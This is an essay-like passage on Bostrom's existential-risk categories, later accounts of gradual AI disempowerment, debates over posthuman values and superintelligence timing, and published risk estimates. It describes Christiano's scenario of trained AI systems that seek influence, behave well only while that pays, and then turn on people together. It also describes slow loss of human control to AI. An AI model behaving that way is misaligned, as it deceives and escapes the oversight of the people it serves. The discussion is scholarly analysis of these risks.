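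The earlier example gives some idea of the trade-off. Suppose competition leaves the hobbyists with 5 percent of all resources, while a singleton would give them either everything or nothing. If value is proportional to resources, the singleton is the better gamble whenever its chance of giving them everything is above 5 percent. Under these assumptions, there is a strong case for a singleton.

But this result depends mostly on the assumptions. A bad singleton might contain a great deal of suffering and so be much worse than nothing. Many people would also say that the first galaxy full of happy people matters more than the twentieth, in which case a secure 5 percent is worth far more than a twentieth of the whole. The gamble looks best to someone who expects competition to wipe out the hobbyists completely, and Bostrom was not confident that it would.

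A singleton that spread through space would also have to control its distant colonies for millions of years. Bostrom suggested giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring. This would require a very reliable way of putting goals into minds, which the builders of the badly programmed superintelligence lacked. If the laws contained a mistake, every colony would inherit it, and there would be no outsiders to do better.

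Bostrom warned that the evolutionary process or the colonization race might be impossible to halt once it had begun, and that the only feasible way to avoid a whimper may be never to start. That is a reason to act early, but early on we also know least about what a good world order would look like. Hanson's model suggests that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave the solar system until economic growth had begun to slow down, whereas over history so far it has tended to speed up. If so, there may be some time before the race to the stars begins, though digital minds could start competing on Earth long before that.

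### Gradual AI catastrophes before posthumanity

Bostrom returned to digital competition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post written while its author was still reading the book, *Superintelligence* describes billions or trillions of roughly human-sized agents in "brutal Malthusian competition". By the end of that decade, other writers were applying the contrast between sudden and gradual disasters to a nearer risk, that people much like those alive today lose control to AI systems.

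The AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the words for the two parts of his *What failure looks like* (2019), "Going out with a whimper" and "Going out with a bang". In the whimper scenario, machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that we can measure than goals we can't. Companies get better at raising profits, and eventually do it mostly by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces reduce reported crime and increase people's sense of security by hiding their failures. People keep correcting these measures for a while, but the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to fix.

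In Christiano's version, there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, and for some time people really do get richer. Our values end up as one weak force among many "by the time we spread through the stars", which is roughly when the trouble starts in Bostrom's whimper.

Because of this difference, Christiano's whimper belongs in another of Bostrom's categories. If people live on under systems they can't steer and never become posthuman, it is a crunch. If an enhanced civilization does arise but human values have little influence in it from the beginning, it is a shriek. It would be a whimper in the 2002 sense only if the civilization were good at first.

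Christiano's bang does not match Bostrom's either. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that helps them get it. During a war or some other emergency, many of them fail or turn on us together, and people permanently lose control. This would probably be very destructive, but it need not cause extinction, and Christiano allowed for a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out. He uses "bang" and "whimper" for different ways people could lose control, while Bostrom's categories describe what happens to intelligent life.

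The bang in Christiano's post is the part that most resembles the evolutionary whimper, because it is Bostrom's selection argument with a sudden ending. Christiano argued that patterns that try to expand their own influence tend to take over any complex system that doesn't suppress them, whether a computer or a whole economy.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made the contrast more formal in 2025. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), she set her account against "decisive" ones, which expect an abrupt and dire event. In hers, less severe harms from AI, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations, accumulate and wear down the systems that society depends on until it collapses irreversibly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes accumulative loss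 of control as small disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event sets off the catastrophe.

An accumulative disaster therefore builds up gradually but ends in a collapse, which a whimper doesn't have. Bostrom would call it a crunch if people survived the collapse but never recovered, and a bang if the collapse killed everyone, however long the build-up had taken. Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe comes about, so it can apply to disasters in any of Bostrom's four categories.

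*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to Bostrom's 2002 idea of a whimper. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't run without us. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, these institutions will no longer depend on us, and much of the reason to look after us will be gone, even if no AI plots to bring this about.

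Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, as Bostrom distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may get richer, but their share of economic influence falls towards zero, until almost all activity serves the purposes of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, as Bostrom did in 2004.

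Bostrom's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* differ in who loses and in the remedy, as well as in when they begin. Bostrom's losers are hobbyists, who could be uploads or AIs, and they lose because of how they spend their time. In *Gradual Disempowerment* the losers are humans, including those who never take a day off. Kulveit and colleagues don't think it is enough to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, because each system could do its job faithfully while the economy as a whole drifted away from human interests. This objection doesn't apply directly to Bostrom's remedy, a friendly superintelligence that would run the whole world order.

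Their doubts about the state do apply to singletons, though. Suppose a government supports people who lose their jobs to AI by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. The government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, so they lose influence over it, and it gains power over them because they need the income. They depend more than before on the state staying benevolent. A world government that taxed workers to support hobbyists would have the same power over the hobbyists, who would have no other country to move to.

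| Account | When the decline begins | How it ends | Category in the 2002 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's evolutionary whimper | After posthumanity | What we value vanishes or becomes negligible | Whimper |
| Christiano's "whimper" | Before posthumanity | People can no longer steer society | Crunch or shriek |
| Christiano's "bang" | Before posthumanity | People suddenly lose control for good | Bang only if everyone dies |
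| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Before posthumanity | Society collapses irreversibly | Crunch, or bang if everyone dies |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Before posthumanity | People lose their influence and perhaps their livelihoods | Crunch or shriek; none if people slowly die out |

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has published the most direct reply to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He welcomes their attention to society but thinks they treat it as passive in the face of technology. He argues that in both accounts feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Many people in history have organized against new technologies or put them to unexpected uses. He expects protest movements, countries that adopt AI at very different speeds, and individuals who resist precisely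 because they feel pushed.

The charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profits on influencing politics and culture, so the means of resistance will weaken too. But Jedlička is right that they say much more about why resistance might fail than about what it would be like. The history is also less reassuring than he suggests, because past technologies still needed people to operate them, which gave those who resisted some leverage.

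Much of the disagreement is about a step in Bostrom's argument for a singleton: whether a society that refuses to compete must fall behind, and whether it matters if it does. Christiano assumed that states that slowed down would quickly lose ground economically and militarily. But a country with a secure nuclear deterrent might refuse to compete, grow more slowly, and keep its territory. It would then lose ground only relative to its rivals. This works as long as its weapons still deter, which is far from certain if its rivals' technology keeps improving.

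Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. If he is right, a slow and unopposed decline is less likely than these accounts suggest, but serious conflict is more likely, and a big enough war could end in a crunch or a bang.

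## What the categories assumed about good and bad outcomes

A gradual loss is a catastrophe only if what people lose was valuable enough. Bostrom included this judgement in his definition of a whimper, which refers to "the things we value", but the other three definitions also contain value judgements. He discussed two of them openly but hardly defended a third, that a future without posthumanity is a failure, which is the one his critics attacked.

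### Posthumanity as the yardstick

A healthy, peaceful humanity that can never enhance itself is a crunch in Bostrom's scheme, even if it lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable. That puts it in the same category as a permanent return to the stone age.

When discussing which existential risks were largest, Bostrom warned readers not to blame technology for them. "Because of the way we have defined existential risks", he explained, a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology our chances of avoiding one would be nil. That conclusion follows from his definition rather than from evidence about the world. Someone who rejected the definition could point out that our ancestors survived for hundreds of thousands of years with very little technology.

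The yardstick also fits badly with Bostrom's test for terminal harm, under which a harm that people survive is terminal only if they can no longer live the sort of life "they aspire to". By that test, a contented population with no wish for enhancement has lost nothing, so its situation is a disaster only if we judge it by somebody else's aspirations.

On a milder reading of the definition, a crunch is a disaster because people lose the choice to become posthuman, and posthumanity matters as one of the things they might have chosen. A crunch requires that humankind's potential be "permanently thwarted". If a society could enhance its members and each generation decided against it, its potential would be unused but not thwarted, because the next generation could still decide otherwise. The regime that nobody can overthrow takes that decision away. The reading doesn't fit technological arrest,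 though, where nobody takes the choice away and becoming posthuman turns out to be too difficult.

### If it were better not to exist

The definition of a bang assumes that it is "not worse to be alive", because calling an extinction a disaster, unlike recognizing that one has happened, requires a theory of the good life. Bostrom admitted this while discussing the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children. He thought they were unlikely to succeed.

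Bostrom mentioned two authorities for the view that it is better not to exist. In Greek myth, Silenus, a companion of the god Dionysus, told this to King Midas. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued for a similar conclusion, although for reasons specific to his system he did not recommend suicide. Bostrom did not try to refute either of them. He counted only *erroneous* collective suicide as an existential risk, and he considered its probability extremely slight. So if the whole species peacefully stopped reproducing, whether that was a bang would depend on whether Schopenhauer was right.

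The assumption that existence is not worse than non-existence allows the two to be equally good. If they were, extinction would be bad for the people who died but would waste nothing afterwards. To count the lost future as a loss, Bostrom also has to assume that future lives would be good. He said so the following year, in an article on what is lost by delaying space colonization, and called it a weak assumption because people commonly think that even present lives are worth living.

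By 2013 Bostrom no longer built the assumption into the definition. All premature extinction now counted as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would consider it relatively benign. He wrote that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one could prevent another that would have been worse. For example, a quick extinction could prevent an eternity of torture, a kind of future that later writers on astronomical suffering took very seriously. He suggested in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself, for the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured a quick end.

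Moving the question about Silenus out of the definition makes extinction easier to classify, but readers still have to answer it when deciding what to do. If a catastrophe need not be bad, then preventing one need not be right, as Bostrom acknowledged.

### Shrieks, whimpers and the meaning of "desirable"

The definition of a shriek depends directly on which outcomes are desirable. "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks", Bostrom wrote, though he listed some anyway because they would count under most reasonable interpretations. Hardly anybody would choose a universe that reflects the whims of one selfish uploaded mind, but people agree much less about outcomes that are not among the worst.

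One possible flawed outcome that Bostrom described in 2013 is a world that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. If the missing ingredient were friendship or knowledge, many people would agree with him. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters would consider the outcome a triumph because nothing important was missing.

The totalitarian shriek has the same difficulty. Bostrom described a world government acting on "mistaken religious or ethical convictions", and the word "mistaken" is essential, because if the convictions were true, the government would be giving people what was most desirable. Its founders would presumably see the tolerant, varied world that Bostrom preferred as the disaster.

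Whimpers depend on values slightly differently, because the definition refers to what "we" value, and "we" are people alive now. A medieval monk who could see modern Europe might conclude that most of what he valued had shrunk to almost nothing. Many modern Europeans would reply that values had improved. If people in the far future stop caring about something we love, we can't know from that alone whether their values have become worse or better. Bostrom wanted a future in which our values were "not corrupted" and if possible improved, but he did not explain how to tell corruption from improvement.

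### An eighty-year delay

Bostrom gave an example in which a small change to the meaning of "desirable" greatly changes what counts as an existential risk. Many people who want a posthuman future also want to live to see it. If a good posthuman world should contain as many as possible of the people now alive, then one that arrives after nearly all of them have died is a shriek, even if it's splendid in every other respect. Bostrom concluded that, on this view, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk.

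In a note, Bostrom put the global death rate at 150,000 people a day. Over eighty years, this comes to about 4.4 billion deaths, compared with a world population of about six billion in 2002. The total is rough, since some of the dead would be people born later, and deaths become more frequent as a population ages. Still, few people alive in 2002 would live to see the transition, since they would be at least eighty by then.

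This disaster would require only that an ordinary human lifetime pass. Bostrom wrote that on this view the daily deaths are already part of an ongoing, potentially existential disaster. The view would also make life extension a way of preventing existential catastrophe. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would be another, since he made an exception for people it had successfully preserved.

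It would also complicate the distinction between endurable and terminal harms. Bostrom classed a worldwide dark age as endurable if it passed, but referred readers in parentheses to the section on shrieks. A dark age that delayed posthumanity by two centuries would be a temporary setback for the species, but everyone alive when it began would lose any chance of becoming posthuman.

Bostrom left open whether we should accept this reading, calling it a "profound axiological problem" (axiology is the theory of value).

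### Delay in *Astronomical Waste*

He returned to delay in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), this time counting everyone who could ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a civilization with advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ per second or fewer. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If we count only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

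Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, although this looks like an argument for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we can affect the date of colonization by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least ten million years.

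By the same figures, the eighty-year delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by eight millionths of a percentage point. We would still lose about 8 × 10³⁷ lives, but nearly all of the future would remain, so the delay wouldn't "drastically" curtail it. On this impersonal view, the delay is not a shriek. In 2013 Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief".

(The title has since acquired a different meaning. A wiki entry also called *Astronomical waste* observes that authors who cite the idea in support of longtermism typically mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion, not the cost of delay.)

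Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist, but sees no loss in a possible person never being born. For her, the loss from sudden extinction would be about forty years of life for each of six billion people. This is a terrible loss, but comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so she might reasonably work on those instead.

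A person-affecting utilitarian's position changes if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from colonizing space. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent, and living for perhaps billions of years might be so large a benefit that even a small chance of it would matter enormously. The person-affecting utilitarian should then want both to prevent extinction and to have the technology arrive before people die of old age. She has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian always chooses safety when the two conflict.

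### Bostrom on timing in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out that balance in detail. He compared developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model gives the average person forty more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, then launching increases life expectancy as long as

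(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If success added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

Few people want to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, so his figures are more useful when applied to a delay. Suppose we could wait eighty years for a perfectly safe superintelligence. A person whose risk of death is one in forty every year has about a 13.5 percent chance of surviving the wait. Their life expectancy, including the years spent waiting, is about 224 years, so launching immediately is better for them as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 84 percent. A total utilitarian using the 2003 figures would accept the same wait to reduce the risk by as little as eight millionths of a percentage point. The two answers differ by a factor of about ten million, and disagreement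 about technology explains hardly any of the difference.

Bostrom did not present the 97 percent figure as a recommendation, and he went on to account for gradual improvements in safety, a preference for earlier benefits, and the diminishing value of each extra year of life. He noted that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, so people evidently don't just add up expected years. With these changes, the best policy in many of his examples is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarized as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best deployment date also varies from person to person, and old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want an early one.

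Olle Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he found "abhorrent" in the circumstances. He was 58, and complained that the race towards superintelligence threatened his chances of reaching 65. By Bostrom's calculation, people of his age have more reason than most to hurry, because they have fewer years to lose. But it is not obviously irrational to prefer seven fairly secure years to a gamble on living for centuries, particularly for someone who also cares about what happens to other people.

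Bostrom had not given up his earlier view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately takes the person-affecting perspective, as one of several that could illuminate the choice, and in a note he still credits the 2003 article with showing that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective. In a preface to the forum version, he explained that he had planned to cover the impersonal perspective too, but had left it for future work that "might never get done". The problem from 2002 is therefore still unresolved, though we now have a much better idea of how much depends on it.

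### Cremer and Kemp on the values behind the definitions

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) used the term "Techno-Utopian Approach" for the outlook they found in Bostrom's early papers and much of the work that followed. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that the effects of some choices on the far future can matter more than their effects on anyone alive). They argued that few people hold all three views and that a field claiming to speak for humanity should not depend on them.

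Cremer and Kemp's evidence about the general public is thin, as they partly admit. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 percent were male and that the median age was in the early thirties. These figures show that utilitarians are a minority among philosophers and that organized transhumanists were an unusual group, but not how many other people would like to live to 300. They also accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but argue that relying exclusively on one is risky when nobody knows which moral view is right.

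Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definitions count this as an existential catastrophe, just as they count extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp thought many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

Bostrom did not say in 2002 that all existential disasters were equally bad, but by 2013 he was calling his classes "of comparable seriousness", and his estimates from that year show why. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10¹⁶ lives. If our descendants colonized space and ran minds on computers, the figure would be at least 10⁵². For someone who values futures by adding up lives, extinction is therefore barely worse than staying on Earth and living well for a billion years, because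 10¹⁶ is negligible next to 10⁵². Anyone who values futures differently would see an enormous moral difference between 10¹⁶ good lives and none.

Grouping stagnation with extinction also matters for action. Bostrom proposed maximizing the probability of avoiding existential disaster of any kind. Taken literally, this rule gives us no reason to adopt a policy that would turn certain extinction into a certain billion years of peaceful stagnation, because both outcomes count as existential disasters. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb and would surely have adopted the policy, but he would have needed some other principle to justify it.

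Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the subjects that the definitions combine. Scientists could study what causes global catastrophes and extinction, while philosophers and the public debated whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. This would work well for an asteroid but less well for a permanent tyranny, which somebody has to judge bad before anyone has a reason to study it as a risk. They conceded that some overlap would be necessary. They also credited Bostrom with making his transhumanist values explicit, which lets critics see and reject them, whereas more abstract definitions may hide similar values.

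Torres, who has traced the field's transhumanist origins, once defined an existential risk as any future event that permanently stops us from exploiting a large part of our "cosmic endowment of negentropy" (roughly, the universe's usable energy) to create astronomical amounts of what we value. This definition, quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, doesn't mention posthumans, but it sets an even higher standard than Bostrom did in 2002, because a posthuman civilization that stayed happily in one solar system would not meet it.

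### What extinction outranks

Schuster and Woods, the literary scholars who wrote *Endgame Philosophy*, objected more to how Bostrom's scheme treated the past than to the future he wanted. He had described even the worst catastrophes in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He classed genocide as a local harm, and his example was the destruction of several Native American nations. Schuster and Woods considered this callous, and thought it came close to rationalizing the suffering of oppressed peoples because something called humanity would survive.

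Schuster and Woods also argued from Bostrom's own definition. People who commit genocide want to change humanity permanently, by eliminating some ways of being human and imposing their own rules on whoever is left. That sounds like a permanent restriction of human potential. They also cited the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte's point that Indigenous peoples have already lived through many of the things other people fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration, so for them the apocalypse is partly in the past.

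Bostrom could reply that a genocide's effect on the whole species is permanent but not drastic, and that "local" describes its scope, not how badly its victims fare. This answers the charge that he thought genocide unimportant. It is a weaker defence of the "ripples" remark, because he also claimed there that the catastrophes of history had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. Whether that is true depends on which total he meant. The Second World War plainly added a great deal to the suffering of the twentieth century, and that addition looks small only when compared with all the lives people have lived or might live, which is a comparison nobody is obliged to make.

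Schuster and Woods sometimes assume that putting two events in different categories means caring about them differently. We can think that genocide is among the worst things people do and also want a separate word for events from which nobody recovers. Bostrom himself relied on our horror of genocide in 2013, when he suggested that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

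Their other complaint concerns his rule about seeking an "okay outcome", meaning one without existential disaster. Since he counts technological arrest as a disaster, a humanity that stays as it is can never be okay. "To just be okay is not okay", they wrote. They asked whether a species that stopped pursuing technological greatness would really be on a plateau, and repeated Picasso's supposed remark after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have invented nothing." Art can deepen human experience without any change to human biology. Bostrom can accept this, since he needs to claim only that other kinds of beings could have much better experiences. That may well be true, although nobody has had such experiences to confirm it.

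### Support from other ethical traditions

Bostrom answered some of these objections before his critics made them. One answer was that a person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to care about existential risk. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for a more just society, the growth of knowledge and art, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end it or drastically limit it.

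Bostrom gave several other reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. According to him, it would frustrate many strong preferences, and most people would probably support preventing it after reasonable deliberation. We may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and a believer might expect God to be displeased if we destroyed His masterpiece. Bostrom also cited an opposing view from James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humankind goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon.

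These arguments are good reasons to avoid bangs, but they give much less support to judging outcomes by whether humanity becomes posthuman. Justice, art and grandchildren would all be possible in the billion-year society that Cremer and Kemp imagined, and Adams stressed continuity with the human past, which becoming posthuman might break. Only the endless search for knowledge that Adams valued might need more than our present brains. Cremer and Kemp similarly argued that the other traditions explain why extinction should concern us, but not the longtermist claim that most of what matters lies in the far future.

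### Moral uncertainty and option value

In his more interesting reply, Bostrom admitted that he might be wrong about what is valuable. He imagined an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other significant effects. We may be unsure whether biodiversity matters for its own sake. But if we are sure that losing it would do no good, we have reason to prevent the loss, just as we have reason to avoid a cave that might contain a lion.

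The argument assumes that the event would not be good. This is reasonable for the biodiversity case, but not for a permanent end to human enhancement, which some people would welcome. They fear that posthumans would be cruel or have nothing in common with us, so they think a world that can never produce posthumans is safer. Someone undecided between their view and Bostrom's has to weigh one possible loss against another and can't simply play safe.

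Uncertainty about values also led Bostrom to an argument from option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until we know more. He suggested that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes for humanity. Even if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everybody agreed on one, we might choose one that only looked good. He therefore thought we should aim for a state in which people have more wisdom, better coordination and greater power to act, with their values intact, and let them decide. On this account, an existential catastrophe is bad because it takes away their chance to decide.

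This is a much better defence of the crunch category than a direct appeal to the joys of posthuman life. It fits the milder reading, since a regime that forbids enhancement forever would be a disaster even for people who think enhancement is probably a mistake, because they might be wrong. It is less clear whether the argument also counts against a free society that never enhances anyone. Its members would keep the option, but Bostrom wanted "far greater intelligence" in those who decide, so they may need some enhancement just to decide well.

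The same argument gives us a reason to be careful about becoming posthuman, since that may be irreversible too. Those who have been transformed will also judge the result by their new values.

Cremer and Kemp objected more generally that we have to decide what is morally valuable before we know which options to protect, because some options are dystopias that nobody wants to keep open. They also doubted that humanity could get through a dangerous period without choosing between conflicting values, since even COVID-19, a much smaller crisis, caused serious disagreements about what a good society is. Their objection seems right about less extreme outcomes, where reasonable people want incompatible futures. It has less force for extinction, which removes every option, or an unbreakable tyranny, which removes nearly all of them.

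Keeping options open also takes time. If people need a century to become wise enough to choose a future well, the impersonal argument for waiting is overwhelming, but nearly everyone alive at the start will die before the choice is made. If their survival is a large part of what we want, that outcome would be a shriek in the terms of Bostrom's 2002 paper.

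## How likely the 2002 paper thought each risk was, and what it advised

Bostrom gave no probability for any single risk on his 2002 list. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, but he offered the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

### The rankings

Bostrom ranked bangs by how likely each was to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, not by how likely each was to happen. Pandemics are fairly common, for example, but naturally occurring disease ranks ninth of eleven.

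Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first. Bostrom thought a self-replicating robot able to destroy the biosphere would be considerably easier to build than a global defence against it, so there would probably be a period before a defence existed when anyone who had the weapon could use it. Governments would struggle to control it because, unlike a nuclear bomb, it needs no rare isotopes or large factories. Even a working defence might not end the danger. He cited an argument that two evenly matched nanotechnology powers would each have overwhelming reasons to build up their weapons and then strike first.

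Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, with nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in ranked above it and an engineered plague directly below. "Something unforeseen" is seventh, above asteroids and comets, so Bostrom thought an unknown danger was more likely to kill us than one that scientists understood quite well. Astronomers could at least estimate that a body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in half a million years.

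Bostrom compared the categories only loosely. He thought a crunch much less probable than a bang. He gave the shrieks "substantial probability" and ranked the transcending upload as the most likely, followed by the flawed superintelligence and then the totalitarian regime. He wrote that both of the whimpers he named appeared to have significant probability, but also that we were very unlikely to meet aliens any time soon and could leave that problem to future generations.

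AI's fourth place among the bangs understates how much of the list concerns it, because machines or uploads also feature in the likeliest shriek and the likeliest whimper. Adding up the probabilities across all four categories might well have put them above nanotechnology, but Bostrom didn't do this, and nobody else can because he didn't give a probability for each risk.

### Where the 25 percent came from

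Bostrom described two ways to estimate our chances of creating a posthuman world. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability, and subtract the total from one. This works only if each probability is the chance that its disaster, rather than any other on the list, is the one that happens. If ten independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance, their probabilities add up to 100 percent, but the chance of escaping all ten is about 35 percent.

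Estimating each risk directly also requires guesses about technologies that don't exist yet. Bostrom raised three questions that nobody could answer in 2002: how much harder it is to design a defence against nanobots than to design a nanobot, how long governments could keep nanotechnology under strict control, and whether superintelligence would arrive first.

The indirect way to estimate the risk starts from general facts about the world, such as the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of life elsewhere. If life often arose on Earth-like planets and went on to colonize space, we should have noticed. So at least one step between a lifeless planet and a visible civilization must be extremely improbable. Bostrom, citing Hanson, called this step the Great Filter. If our ancestors have already passed it, the lack of visible life doesn't suggest that we are in danger. If they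 haven't, perhaps almost every civilization that reaches a certain level of technology destroys itself.

The filter may be behind us, because the origin of self-replicating molecules, the appearance of complex cells or the evolution of sex might each have been improbable enough to explain why we see no alien civilizations. Bostrom therefore thought the Fermi paradox told us little about our own prospects. He added that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, especially if it were multicellular, because it would suggest that the early steps were easy and that the filter was still ahead of us.

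The other indirect arguments contributed less than one might expect. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to our actual situation. His own simulation argument implies that anyone confident of not living in a simulation must accept either that we will almost certainly never reach posthumanity or that almost no posthuman civilization contains people who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He called this conclusion pessimistic, but the second alternative need not be bad, since a good civilization might forbid such simulations.

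Bostrom also considered whether people are biased about risk. In one survey, 94 percent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and people may be equally optimistic about their species. But the evidence is mixed, and he warned that it is hard to apply findings about personal risks to existential ones. Expertise doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

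Bostrom gave his "subjective opinion" that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent "would be misguided", and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He didn't show how the arguments he had weighed lead to this figure. They hardly could, because by his own account the Fermi paradox is nearly neutral and the doomsday argument doesn't apply, and the simulation argument gives no number. So the 25 percent is mostly a direct judgement about the technologies on his list.

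He gave no date for it either, although he was thinking mainly of the next couple of centuries when he compared the risks. He added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were about 1 percent, so his general case for studying it doesn't depend on the higher figure.

### Later estimates, and how AI overtook nanotechnology

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Respondents gave their best guesses at the chance that various dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19 percent.

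| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

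AI is the only danger with the same median estimate for killing a billion people as for killing everyone. For every other danger, the median for extinction is at most half the median for a billion deaths. The respondents apparently thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also suspected several biases, including the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when it is broken into parts. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also presumably more worried about them than most.

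In 2013 Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. In a note he mentioned the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1 percent a year, or about 9.5 percent over a century. But the review used that figure to decide how heavily to discount future costs, so it is hardly an independent study of the danger.

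In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI that doesn't share our aims at 1 in 10, more than all the other sources combined. He meant these figures to show the right order of magnitude, and they allow for his expectation that people will start taking the risks more seriously.

| Source | Whose judgement | Event | Period | Probability |
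|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | His own | Existential disaster | None given | At least 25% |
| Stern Review, 2006 | An assumption for discounting | Human extinction | A century | 9.5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Bostrom, 2013 | His summary of others' estimates | Existential risk | This century | 10–20% |
| Ord, 2020 | His own | Existential catastrophe | The next century | About 17% |

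Bostrom's figure and the later, lower ones measure different things. The 2008 poll covered only extinction, so the same people would presumably have given a higher figure if it had included crunches and shrieks. An estimate with no deadline should also be higher than one that stops in 2100. A reader could therefore accept both the 19 percent and the 25 percent.

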